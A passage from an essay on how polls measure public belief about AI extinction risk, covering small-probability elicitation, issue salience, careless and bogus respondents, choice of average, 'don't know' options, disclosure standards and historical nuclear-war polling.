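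Some people who answer 0% when asked about a risk feel invulnerable, which matters to health officials because they may not protect themselves. Others have a small chance in mind and round it down. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked participants to estimate their chance of catching H1N1 swine flu and their chance of dying from it if they did. A two-step procedure let participants give more precise answers between 0 and 1%. The researchers concluded that this procedure measured feelings of invulnerability more precisely and more validly than a single question.

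The same procedure could show how many of the 134 participants who typed 0 in 2018 for the chance of extinction in the next 50 years thought it was impossible. But it would hardly change the typical estimate. The median in the tournament's first public survey was 5%, and people who answered 1% or less would stay below the median however finely they divided their answers. Rounding down therefore cannot explain why the median fell to 1 in 15 million in the second survey, which must have changed the answers of people who had first given a chance of several percent.

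This makes the two-step procedure less likely to push answers down than a list of rare events, because only people who have already chosen a very low number see the finer choices. The rest get no hint that a tiny answer is normal. The drawback is that someone who types 5% because it sounds small never learns that smaller answers are available.

Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, write that asking people about a very unlikely event may itself raise their estimate of its probability, whatever the response scale. In ordinary life, people tend to ignore such events or treat their probability as zero, but they give them too much weight when asked to think about them. After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the institute planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities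 and how accurate they are in simulated worlds, where researchers know the right answer. It was also considering asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plan, suggested asking people for the order of magnitude before the exact number. A respondent would first choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This requires no knowledge of lightning, but the ranges could act as anchors, just as the ten examples may have done.

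Researchers can at least find out which methods work for events with known rates. A team led by Pavel Atanasov has been comparing ways to ask about low probabilities. In data from a few hundred people, some produced more accurate forecasts than others, though in September 2024 Karger did not yet know whether that would hold up. The best method for lightning may not be the best for AI, because past deaths provide a base rate only for lightning. Karger proposed approaching the harder cases gradually, for instance by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years' time, when today's rate will still be relevant but may no longer apply.

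## Naming threats unprompted, choosing from a list and ranking priorities

Someone who tells a pollster that the chance of extinction is 5% may never have thought about it before being asked. Researchers therefore measure salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted or how high it ranks among a person's priorities. AI scores much lower on these measures than on questions about concern. Depending on the survey, between 6% and 24% of people have named it, picked it from a list or ranked it among their main issues.

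### Free recall

Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to inform the public about threats to humanity's survival, has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, with the most probable first. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if any answer refers to AI, including "robots" or "computers" but not "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Each survey sampled about 300 adults on Prolific.

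The rise from 7% to 24% is far too large to be due to chance. The changes between individual surveys are less certain, because with samples of 300, two surveys must differ by more than about 5 or 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The latest rise of 9 points meets that threshold, but the 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024 does not. The Observatory calls the method rough and puts little weight on the 24% alone, because some participants did not take every question seriously and others contradicted themselves. It has more confidence in the trend.

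"Aware" may be the wrong word for what the question measures. Readers of the results objected that a person could know the arguments about AI and still think three other causes more likely. The Observatory doubted that this mattered much, because it thought most people find the idea of extinction almost absurd and few seriously worry about three other causes. But respondents can fill the three spaces with causes they don't seriously worry about.

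Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 1,452 British adults on Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024, and the great majority gave three answers. Climate change was the most common, named by 58% of people, followed by nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% named AI, about the same as natural disasters (10%) and well behind asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). Anyone who named the top three had no space left for AI, even if they would have put it fourth.

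The 9% is lower than the 15% that the Observatory found in the United States a few months earlier, and the gap is slightly too large to be chance. Americans may think about AI more than Britons do, but the methods also differed. Rethink Priorities weighted its sample to match the British adult population, including by vote in the 2024 general election, and did not list "computers" among the answers that counted as AI.

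Researchers have to sort open answers into categories before counting them, and the categories affect the result. Rethink Priorities had a language model assign each answer to one of 20 categories and check the assignments, and then people reviewed them. Answers that mentioned war but not nuclear weapons had their own category. When this is combined with the category for weapons of mass destruction, 75% of people named one or the other, which puts war ahead of climate change. Many of those who wrote only "war" probably meant nuclear war, since it is hard to see how any other kind could kill everyone.

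This work also makes free recall expensive, which is why Rethink Priorities left the question out of its larger regular survey. The expense may be worthwhile, because Geer's experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991) found that, on balance, people's answers to open questions do reflect the concerns that matter to them.

### Choosing from a list

Respondents who choose from a list don't have to recall threats from memory. Rethink Priorities compared its results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons could choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens the same kind of question on 14–16 August 2025.

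| Cause of extinction | Free recall, Britain, 2024 | List, Britain, 2023 | List, United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The list nearly doubled the share for AI and cut the share for climate change by a third, partly because people gave fewer answers. The percentages in the British list poll add up to about two choices per person, compared with about three in free recall. The American figures, excluding "don't know" answers, add up to 208%. People who have to fill three boxes usually name three threats, while people who may tick "up to three" options often stop at one or two.

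If the British respondents to the list had each made three choices, with the extra ones spread in proportion, 57% would have chosen climate change, almost the same share as in free recall. This adjustment is crude, because nobody can tick the same box twice and so popular options have less room to grow. But it suggests that the lower figure for climate change comes mostly from respondents ticking fewer boxes. The same adjustment raises AI from 17% to about 26%, nearly three times its share in free recall. Adjusting for the number of choices therefore widens the gap for AI and makes it harder to explain.

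Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, which it calls speculative. People may not think of extinction from AI on their own, but find it plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, and feel more comfortable choosing it when it appears on a pollster's list.

Embarrassment is probably the weaker explanation, because people who type answers into an online form have no interviewer to impress. YouGov's American list also included a zombie apocalypse and an alien invasion, which drew 3% and 2%, so listing a cause is not enough to make it respectable. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell a random half of the respondents that strange-sounding answers are welcome and, once everyone has answered, ask them all whether they had thought of AI. If embarrassment keeps people from naming AI, more of the encouraged group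 should name it.

The options on the list may also contribute to the difference. People who answer in their own words can name famine, overpopulation, pollution or a shortage of resources, and each of these takes up one of their three answers. YouGov's American list covered these only under "other", so people who would have named them had to choose another option or choose fewer.

Both methods make respondents choose between threats, which can distort comparisons between groups. In the American poll, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. The 6-point gap on AI could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it may only mean that more Republicans had a choice left for AI because so few had used one on climate change. Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party,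 tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised its dangers. They were also much less likely than others to name climate change. When YouGov asked people to rate their concern about AI alone in early 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

Competition between threats also explains why far fewer people choose a threat from a list than say they are concerned about it. In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Two months later, 16% chose AI as one of the most likely causes. Even if everyone in the 16% was concerned, roughly a quarter of the public must have been concerned about AI without choosing it.

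### Ranking AI against other political issues

Lists of extinction risks compare AI only with other disasters, but voters also have rent, hospital bills and wars to think about. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reported that 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

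Only about 2% of voters (27% minus 25%) both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. They make up about 7% of those who thought extinction likely. The other 4% who ranked AI highly make up about 5% of the remaining voters. Rounding could move these shares by a couple of points, but thinking that AI would probably end humanity would still have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue. Most of those who ranked it highly must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres.

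A top-two question is a severe test, however, because a voter who would have put AI third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Pollsters who let people rate issues one at a time get much higher numbers. According to EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85% of 1,119 US adults cited the economy as a concern in the midterm elections, 84% living costs and 64% the war with Iran. Those figures total 233%, while a top-two question allows only 200% across all issues. Ratings also let one group score higher than another on every issue. Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that Democrats in Gallup's pre-election poll attached more importance than Republicans to most issues. If everyone made exactly two choices, each party's percentages would add up to 200%, so a Democratic lead on some issues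 would mean a Republican lead on others.

The warnings about AI in September 2026 did not make it a leading issue in the November midterms. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), published on 8 October, reports a Pew survey in which the economy came first for voters of both parties. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list three weeks later. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AI was well behind the economy and living costs in an AP-NORC survey that asked about it. These results are compatible with a rise above the 6% of early June, since AI could have gained ground and still trailed by a long way.

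The same article reports that 72% of people in another poll opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People evidently hold firm views on AI when it affects them directly. Jain makes a similar point about jobs. Voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

Napolitan News Service (2026) has consistently found economic issues at the top, both when respondents choose from a list and when they answer in their own words. In its open-ended survey of 2,000 registered voters on 17–18 June, 30% of Democrats named the economy and 14% named Donald Trump, an answer that most lists of policy issues would leave out.

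### The most important problem today

The best-known open-ended question on priorities dates from the 1930s, when George Gallup began asking people to name the most important problem facing the country today. Gallup (2026) still asks it every month. The answers in the 1980s puzzled researchers because large minorities of Americans told pollsters that nuclear war was likely within ten years, yet few named it as the country's most important problem, except briefly in the middle of the decade.

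A 1986 article by Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick on open questions and the threat of nuclear war found that the format of a question can change the distribution of answers. When researchers asked people why they had not chosen the threat of nuclear war, the most frequent explanation was that it was "something to worry about for the distant future", whereas unemployment, inflation or budget cuts were problems here and now. Rendall (2022) quotes this finding in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* to help explain why the public tolerates a risk it considers grave.

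These answers suggest that Gallup's wording contributes to the result. The question covers only one country and the present, so a global threat that may happen in 30 years is not a natural answer. Yeager, Larson, Krosnick and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*. In September 2009 they randomly assigned 906 members of a probability-based online panel to four versions of the question.

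| Most important or serious problem | Economy or unemployment | Climate or environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Facing the world in the future if nothing is done to stop it | 10% | 25% | 2% |

The environment went from almost no mentions to first place. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November found nearly the same shift, from 2% to 21%. A third experiment, with 3,486 people and 12 versions of the question, separated the effects of the wording changes. Asking about the world instead of the country raised mentions of the environment by about 10 points, asking about the future raised them by 6, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" raised them by 2. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no difference.

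The last phrase was included for people who expect a problem to be solved. Someone may think climate change would be disastrous but leave it off a list of future problems because they trust governments to deal with it. The small effect suggests that few people left the environment out for that reason.

The share naming nuclear weapons hardly changed, and never exceeded 3% in the first two surveys, whichever version people answered. If nuclear weapons ranked low only because the threat seemed remote in time, they should have risen along with the environment. Some people may have had them in mind when they answered "terrorism", which went from 2% to 10%, or "war". The Cold War had also been over for nearly 20 years, so fewer people may have thought about nuclear weapons. The explanation respondents gave in the 1980s may well have been sincere, but it does not apply to 2009.

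Too few people in these experiments named AI for it to get its own category. Repeating the experiments now would show whether people treat AI like climate change, which they rank highly when asked about a time far enough in the future, or like nuclear weapons, which they leave out even then. Many surveys still ask only about the present. CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal* describes a 2020 poll for the International Committee of the Red Cross in which millennials chose the most important issues affecting people around the world "today". Corruption came first with 54%, global warming was eighth with 40%, and nuclear war was far down the list.

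### Why a grave threat can rank low

Low salience may mean that a belief is shallow. A respondent who says that AI will probably end humanity, but ranks AI below petrol prices as a concern, may have given the first answer without much thought. Or the respondent may really hold the belief but see the threat as too distant, or too far beyond their control, to dwell on.

Some evidence suggests that public beliefs about nuclear weapons are shallow. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the public knows little about them and seldom thinks about them, and cites experiments in which support for using them was easy to change. Rendall cites research in which 39% of Europeans at least partly agreed that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, and 80% at least partly agreed that the prospect frightened them. These figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% agreed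 with both statements. Some of them may have become frightened only when asked, though people who agreed only in part could hold both views without contradiction.

But people can have shallow opinions about policy and still have a deep fear of the threat itself. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that Americans had pictured nuclear war in much the same way for decades, across age groups, incomes and political views. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who had a one-third chance of dying from it, believed that nothing could change the odds, seldom worried and went on with normal life. Few people would take the friend's lack of worry as a sign of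 doubt about the diagnosis.

The television film *The Day After*, broadcast in November 1983, showed the aftermath of a nuclear attack on the United States. People thought about nuclear war more often after the broadcast, whether or not they had watched it, but this effect faded within several weeks. The film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was or on the policies they favoured. If people had made up their beliefs about the threat on the spot, those beliefs should have been easier to change.

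Fiske also compared ordinary people with antinuclear activists. The activists' attitudes were only somewhat more extreme, but they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believed citizens could help prevent it. This fits the idea that a sense of control turns a belief into a priority, but campaigning could also make people think about the subject more and feel more effective.

General apathy is a less convincing explanation. Rendall describes a survey at the University of New Hampshire in the 1980s in which 44% of students put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more, and 88% did not expect or want to survive one. More than half were involved in causes such as human rights or the environment, but only 12% were involved in anything directly related to the nuclear arms race. They were willing to act on problems they thought they could influence. Similarly, a 1987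 survey found that Britons thought their country could do nothing to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

Feeling powerless may also lower people's ratings of how serious a threat is. Rendall cites research suggesting that people are more likely to consider a problem serious when they believe it has a relatively easy solution. If so, people who see no way to stop a catastrophe may call it less serious as well as ranking it low, and a pollster would wrongly conclude that they don't care about it.

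The evidence suggests that people really believe nuclear war is a threat but feel unable to influence it. The evidence of real belief is weaker for AI. The share of Americans who name AI as a cause of extinction has more than tripled since late 2022, so opinion has had little time to settle. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain compares this to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

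The Argument's poll fits either explanation. The 25% who expected extinction but did not rank AI highly may have answered the first question casually, or they may have thought their vote could change nothing. Asking everyone who expects extinction whether the government could prevent it would help show which explanation is right. If powerlessness is the reason, those who say yes should rank AI much higher than those who say no.

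## Who answers, careless answers and the choice of average

Some people who tell a pollster that AI will probably end humanity have not read the question, and a few are joking. Such answers hardly change a poll's result when about half of the public sincerely holds a view, but when only a few percent do, they can double the apparent number of people who hold it.

Suppose a share *e* of respondents answer carelessly, and each of them has a chance *q* of landing on a particular answer. If *p* is the share of sincere respondents who give that answer, the poll will show

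observed = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*.

If 4% of a poll's respondents answer carelessly and choose "yes" half the time, a true 2% appears as 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 50% = 3.9%, almost twice the real figure. A true 46%, the share who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending humanity, appears as 46.2%. The error is *e*(*q* − *p*), where *e* is the share of careless respondents, *q* is how often they choose "yes" and *p* is the true figure. The error disappears when careless respondents choose "yes" as often as everyone else. The poll can never show less than *eq*, in this case 2%, even if no sincere respondent holds the view.

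People who answer as a joke probably pick the strangest option, so their *q* may be close to 100% for an alien invasion and zero for a pandemic. On YouGov's August 2025 list of possible causes of extinction, 3% of Americans picked zombies and 2% picked aliens. So at most 5% were joking in this way, too few to explain the 16% who picked AI.

### Bogus respondents in opt-in panels

In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several irrelevant answers to open questions or approved of everything. Some had pasted the question into a search engine and copied out biographies of George Washington. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of the opt-in samples and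 1% of two panels recruited from random addresses.

Bogus respondents tended to give favourable answers rather than random ones. In the study, 78% of them approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of the health care law known as Obamacare, so *q*, the share of them who choose a given answer, was about 80% for a favourable answer. If bogus respondents make up 7% of the sample (*e*), a true 2% would appear as 7.5% and a true 46% as 48.4%. Their likely answer to a question about extinction is less clear, because "very concerned" may not be the reply they think will please. Ordinary checks caught few of them, and 84% passed an attention check that told them to select "Silver".

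A later Pew study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), asked questions to which the true answer is almost certainly "no". In an opt-in sample, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. At least one of four such questions got a yes from 18% of the sample. The two studies defined bogus answers differently, so these results do not show that the problem has tripled since 2019.

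Removing suspected bogus respondents improved the data, cutting the share who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions from 7% to 1%. But a commercial screening service flagged nearly half of the sample, so the two methods disagreed widely about who was bogus. Keeping only people whom Pew could match to voter records made the data worse, because about half of respondents declined to give their name and address, and they turned out to be more honest than the rest.

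The worst errors concern young adults. An opt-in YouGov poll for The Economist in December 2023 found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed when Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

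If the true share for the Holocaust statement is 3% and every careless person agreed with it, the formula implies that about 18% of the poll's under-30s answered carelessly. If careless people agreed half the time, the figure is 36%. In the same poll, 48% of under-30s opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's panel. Careless answers at those rates would raise Pew's figure only to between 33% and 37%, so the rest of the gap must have another source, such as the kind of young person who joins an online panel.

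### What this means for the age gap

The table shows whether careless answers could have produced the 30-point gap in concern about AI between the youngest and oldest adults in YouGov's April 2023 poll. Its calculations assume that 20% of the under-30s and none of the older group answered carelessly, then solve the formula for *p*, the share of sincere young respondents who were concerned.

| Question | Aged 65+ | Under 30, as published | Under 30, if *q* = 50% | Under 30, if *q* = 80% |
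|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 30% | 60% | 63% | 55% |
| Concerned about humanity ending from any cause | 29% | 62% | 65% | 58% |
| Human extinction likely within 10 years | 13% | 30% | 25% | 18% |

The age gap in worry about AI remains at least 25 points after allowing for careless answers. Careless answers could explain the whole gap only if 43% of under-30s had answered carelessly and all of those careless respondents had chosen a worried answer. The gap on extinction within a decade is much less certain. It could shrink from 17 points to about 5, because fewer people gave that answer and careless responses therefore make up a larger share of the total.

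The same YouGov poll found an age gap about as large on alien invasions and asteroids as on AI, but none on nuclear weapons or world war, which supports some caution. Careless answers would produce this pattern, since they raise the measured share most for rare beliefs and very little for a view that two thirds of people already hold. Older people's memories of the Cold War could also explain it.

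The order of the options may also add to the gap. Careless respondents tend to choose from the top of a list. Across 13 questions, Mercer found that showing an answer first instead of last raised its share by 11 points on average among under-30s and 3 points among people aged 65 and older. A scale that always begins with "very concerned" would therefore make young people look more worried than they are.

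When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in June 2023 about the Center for AI Safety's statement, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, although a majority still agreed. This is evidence against a habit of saying yes, which would have made them less likely to disagree.

Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, defends YouGov as one of the better firms using opt-in samples and notes that opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election. Sides argues that readers should mainly be cautious about findings that depend on a small subgroup and a controversial question. The national figure of 46% is therefore more reliable than the figures by age.

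### People who join online panels

Even sincere answers can produce misleading estimates if the people who give them differ from people who never take surveys. In 2019 YouGov estimated that 2.7% of British adults were problem gamblers. Health surveys that sent interviewers to randomly chosen homes had estimated 0.7% in 2016 and 0.4% in 2018. To explain the difference, *How survey mode affects estimates of the prevalence of gambling harm* (Sturgis and Kuha, 2022) compared eight surveys that used the same nine questions.

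Careless clicking could in principle explain the whole difference, but online panels recruited at random also gave high estimates, and Pew found few bogus respondents in such panels. Each of the nine questions scores 0 to 3, and a total of 8 makes someone a problem gambler, so a person who clicked at random would average 13.5 and almost always qualify. If fewer than 3% of respondents did this, the measured rate of problem gambling would rise from 0.4% to 2.7%. The share with any sign of gambling harm was about 4% in the health surveys and between 7.4% and 16% in the online ones. Sturgis and Kuha concluded that online samples contained too many people who gamble online and gamble often. In one panel, people who seldom used the internet were also the most likely to drop out.

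Later experiments complicated this conclusion. In *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned members of a British panel to answer online or by telephone. The share reporting signs of gambling harm was 4.4 points higher online, presumably because people were embarrassed to admit problems to an interviewer. Invitations that mentioned betting also drew more gamblers than invitations that mentioned health, raising the share who had gambled in the past year by 4 points. Part of the original gap therefore came from underestimates in the interviews, not from errors in the online polls.

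A similar bias could affect polls on AI. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. A panel with 10 percentage points too many frequent users and 10 points too few people who never used AI would overstate concern by 2.6 points, which is small next to the effects of wording. Leaving out people who are never online can't add much more error. They were about 7% of US adults in 2021, so even if none of them were concerned, a 46% result would fall only to 43%.

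YouGov corrects some of this bias through sample matching. The firm draws a random sample of people from a large census survey and then looks in its panel for members who resemble them. It weights the result by traits that include education, party and past vote. When Pew compared online survey firms, YouGov, which Pew called "Vendor I", did best, ahead even of Pew's own randomly recruited panel. YouGov says both Pew and Scott Clement of The Washington Post attributed this to the use of traits beyond basic demographics, such as party and ideology.

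Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) found that even the most effective adjustment removed only about 30% of the original bias, and that the choice of traits to weight by mattered more than the statistical method. In one comparison, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 respondents cut the modelled margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points. YouGov did not weight its April 2023 poll by AI or internet use, so it could correct for those only indirectly. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities weighted its own results by internet use and found that this made little difference.

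Probability samples contain far fewer bogus respondents than nonprobability samples, but their sincere respondents may still be unusual. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) reports that only 2 or 3 in 100 people invited to the most rigorous American polls now take part. It cites an earlier analysis by Enns and Jake Rothschild, in which all 81 probability polls from the last two months of the 2020 campaign overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Enns and Marshall work for a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample, but the low response rates are hard to dispute.

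### Mean, median and most common answer

When a survey asks for a percentage, a writer has to choose which average to report. Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 Americans in June 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the results to match the population, it estimated that the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. It also estimated that about 13% of people would answer exactly zero.

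Ten invented answers show how this can happen: 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 83%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% and the mean is 26%, as in the survey. The three highest answers make up about three quarters of the sum of all ten. If the most pessimistic person said 53% instead of 83%, the mean would fall to 23%, but the median would stay at 15%. If someone who said 1% switched to one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower, the mean would drop by only 0.1 points. An answer can be at most 26 points below a mean of 26%, but up to 74 points above it.

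Careless answers affect these averages differently. The formula also works for a mean, with *q* as the average careless answer. If 4% of people type random numbers averaging 50%, a true mean of 5% is measured as 6.8%, but the median barely moves unless few people hold opinions near it.

High answers affect the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of *n* answers is the *n*th root of their product, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. For answers of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 3.7% and the geometric mean is 1%. The geometric mean suits risks for which people's estimates span many orders of magnitude. But a single answer of zero makes it zero, and 13% of people answered zero in the June 2023 survey, so that survey's geometric mean would be 0%.

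Researchers can drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, but the choice changes the result, and nobody knows which number a person who typed zero would have accepted. Dropping the zero from the ten invented answers gives a geometric mean of 12.5%. Replacing it with 0.1% gives 7.7%, and with 0.0001%, 3.9%.

The median describes a person in the middle of the public, while the mean combines all respondents' estimates, weighted equally, into one forecast. "Americans see a one in four chance of extinction" is therefore a poor summary of a survey in which half of them said 15% or less. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the distribution of answers instead of a single figure. A chart would show the cluster near zero, the long tail of high estimates, and any pile of answers at 50% from people who may have meant "I don't know".

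### Offering "don't know"

Not all polls let people say they are unsure. YouGov's questions about extinction offered that option, and 13% to 19% of respondents chose it. Without it, some of them would have skipped the question and the rest would have had to pick a side. The table shows the results if the unsure respondents had split like everyone else, and if they had all given the worried answer.

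| YouGov question, April 2023 | Worried answer | Unsure | If the unsure split like the rest | If all gave the worried answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 46% | 13% | 53% | 59% |
| Extinction likely within 10 years | 18% | 16% | 21% | 34% |
| Extinction likely within 1,000 years | 51% | 19% | 63% | 70% |

A pollster could thus turn a minority concerned about AI into a majority by removing the option to answer "unsure". These figures are only bounds, because YouGov did not randomly withhold that option from half of its sample. People who are unsure may lean towards "not concerned", and forcing them to choose would then hardly change the share who are concerned.

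A neutral option has a similar effect. Rethink Priorities asked the same people, in random order, whether they agreed with the statement on AI extinction and whether they supported it. Agreement was 59% and support 58%, but 26% disagreed while only 22% were opposed. The neutral share was 12% on the agreement question and 18% on the support question. Critics were more hesitant to oppose the statement than to disagree with it. Reports that leave out neutral answers would give 69% agreement and 72% support.

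### What pollsters should disclose

A reader can check for most of these problems only if the pollster publishes enough detail. The code in AAPOR's *Standards and Ethics* (2026) requires researchers to disclose the following when they release results:

1. how they collected the data, such as by survey or focus group
2. who paid for the research and who carried it out
3. the exact questions and answer options, with any earlier material likely to influence the answers
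4. the population the results describe
5. how they found respondents, including whether the sample was random, opt-in or generated by AI, and what they paid people
6. the method of interviewing and the languages offered
7. the dates
8. the number of interviews and the precision of the results
9. how they weighted the data
10. what they did to catch careless or fake answers
11. the limitations of the design
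12. any use of AI in collecting or processing the data, and how people checked it

A pollster who uses an opt-in sample may report a measure of precision only with a detailed description of the model it is based on. Otherwise the report must state that the sample was not random and explain how that affects the conclusions. Some details, such as how a panel recruits and keeps its members, can be left out of the report if the pollster provides them within 30 days of a request.

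Rethink Priorities' statement for June 2023 follows the eleven headings of the earlier standard, AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021), which had no separate item on AI. It names Rethink Priorities as both sponsor and pollster, describes the statistical model, and says that respondents came from Prolific and received £0.60 for a survey of about four minutes. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI had no particular reason to sign up. Of 2,503 people, 96 did not finish, did not meet the criteria or did not pass two attention checks. Pew's results suggest that many careless respondents would have passed such checks.

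According to the statement, Rethink Priorities asked three other questions about AI and withheld them for private analysis. Readers therefore cannot tell whether those questions came before the one on extinction or what they might have brought to respondents' minds.

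## What nuclear war polling since 1945 shows

In spring 1945, a few months before the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, NORC asked Americans whether they expected the country to get into another war within 25 years. TIME reported that 36% did, another 23% expected one within 50 years, and 20% thought the Second World War would be the last. Pollsters have asked versions of this question ever since, while YouGov first asked about AI ending the human race in 2023.

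Early nuclear polls often asked about defence. In June 1946, 54% of Americans thought the United States would work out an effective defence against the atomic bomb before other nations could use it against them. When the question asked instead about a defence before other countries "learn how to make it", 40% expected one. The August results were similar, at 56% and 40%. Part of the gap was reasonable because a country has to build a bomb before it can use one, so the second version set an earlier deadline. *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986), a collection of 79 polls that includes these results, warns that answers about nuclear defence are "extremely sensitive to question wording".

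### Gallup's five-year question

From 1950 to 1965 Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether they expected another world war within five years. Tom W. Smith compiled the answers in 1988 and reprinted them with the exact question wordings in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (2003). The table gives about half of the results.

| Date | Yes | No | Don't know | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
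| October 1950 | 65% | 20% | 15% | "Will find itself in" |
| March 1951 | 76% | 16% | 8% | "Will find itself in" |
| April 1953 | 46% | 28% | 26% | "Will find itself in" |
| December 1954 | 50% | 31% | 19% | "Will find itself in" |
| April 1957 | 35% | 49% | 17% | "Best guess" |
| November 1957 | 34% | 43% | 23% | "Likely to get into" |
| August 1959 | 19% | 56% | 25% | "Likely to get into" |
| October 1959 | 31% | 32% | 37% | "Likely to get into" |
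| September 1961 | 53% | 34% | 13% | "Likely to get into" |
| April 1963 | 24% | 58% | 18% | "Likely to get into" |
| June 1965 | 34% | 53% | 12% | "Likely to get into" |

In most polls up to 1954, interviewers asked whether the country "will find itself in another world war" in the coming year, and then in the next five years. In April 1957 they began with "Everybody hopes there will not be another world war" and asked for a best guess. After that they asked whether the country was likely to get into one.

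The fall from 50% in 1954 to 35% in 1957 is hard to interpret because more than two years had passed, the wording had changed, and interviewers no longer asked about the next year first. The changes after November 1957 are much easier to trust because the wording stayed the same. Expectations of war rose by 34 points between August 1959 and September 1961, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the superpowers clashed over Berlin. By comparison, the largest change in answers to YouGov's question about AI was 10 points.

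Some changes have no obvious cause. The share expecting war rose 12 points between August and October 1959, although the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had just made a friendly visit to the United States. The share without an opinion rose by the same amount. A researcher with only these two readings might have wrongly attributed the change to an event.

Changing who is asked a question can affect the results as much as changing its wording. In April 1963, 5% of Americans expected a world war within the next year, the lowest level of the 1950s and 1960s. But Gallup had asked only the 24% who expected a war within five years. In March 1966 it asked everyone, and 21% said yes. The Vietnam War had escalated in the meantime, so part of the rise was probably real, but the two polls can't show how much.

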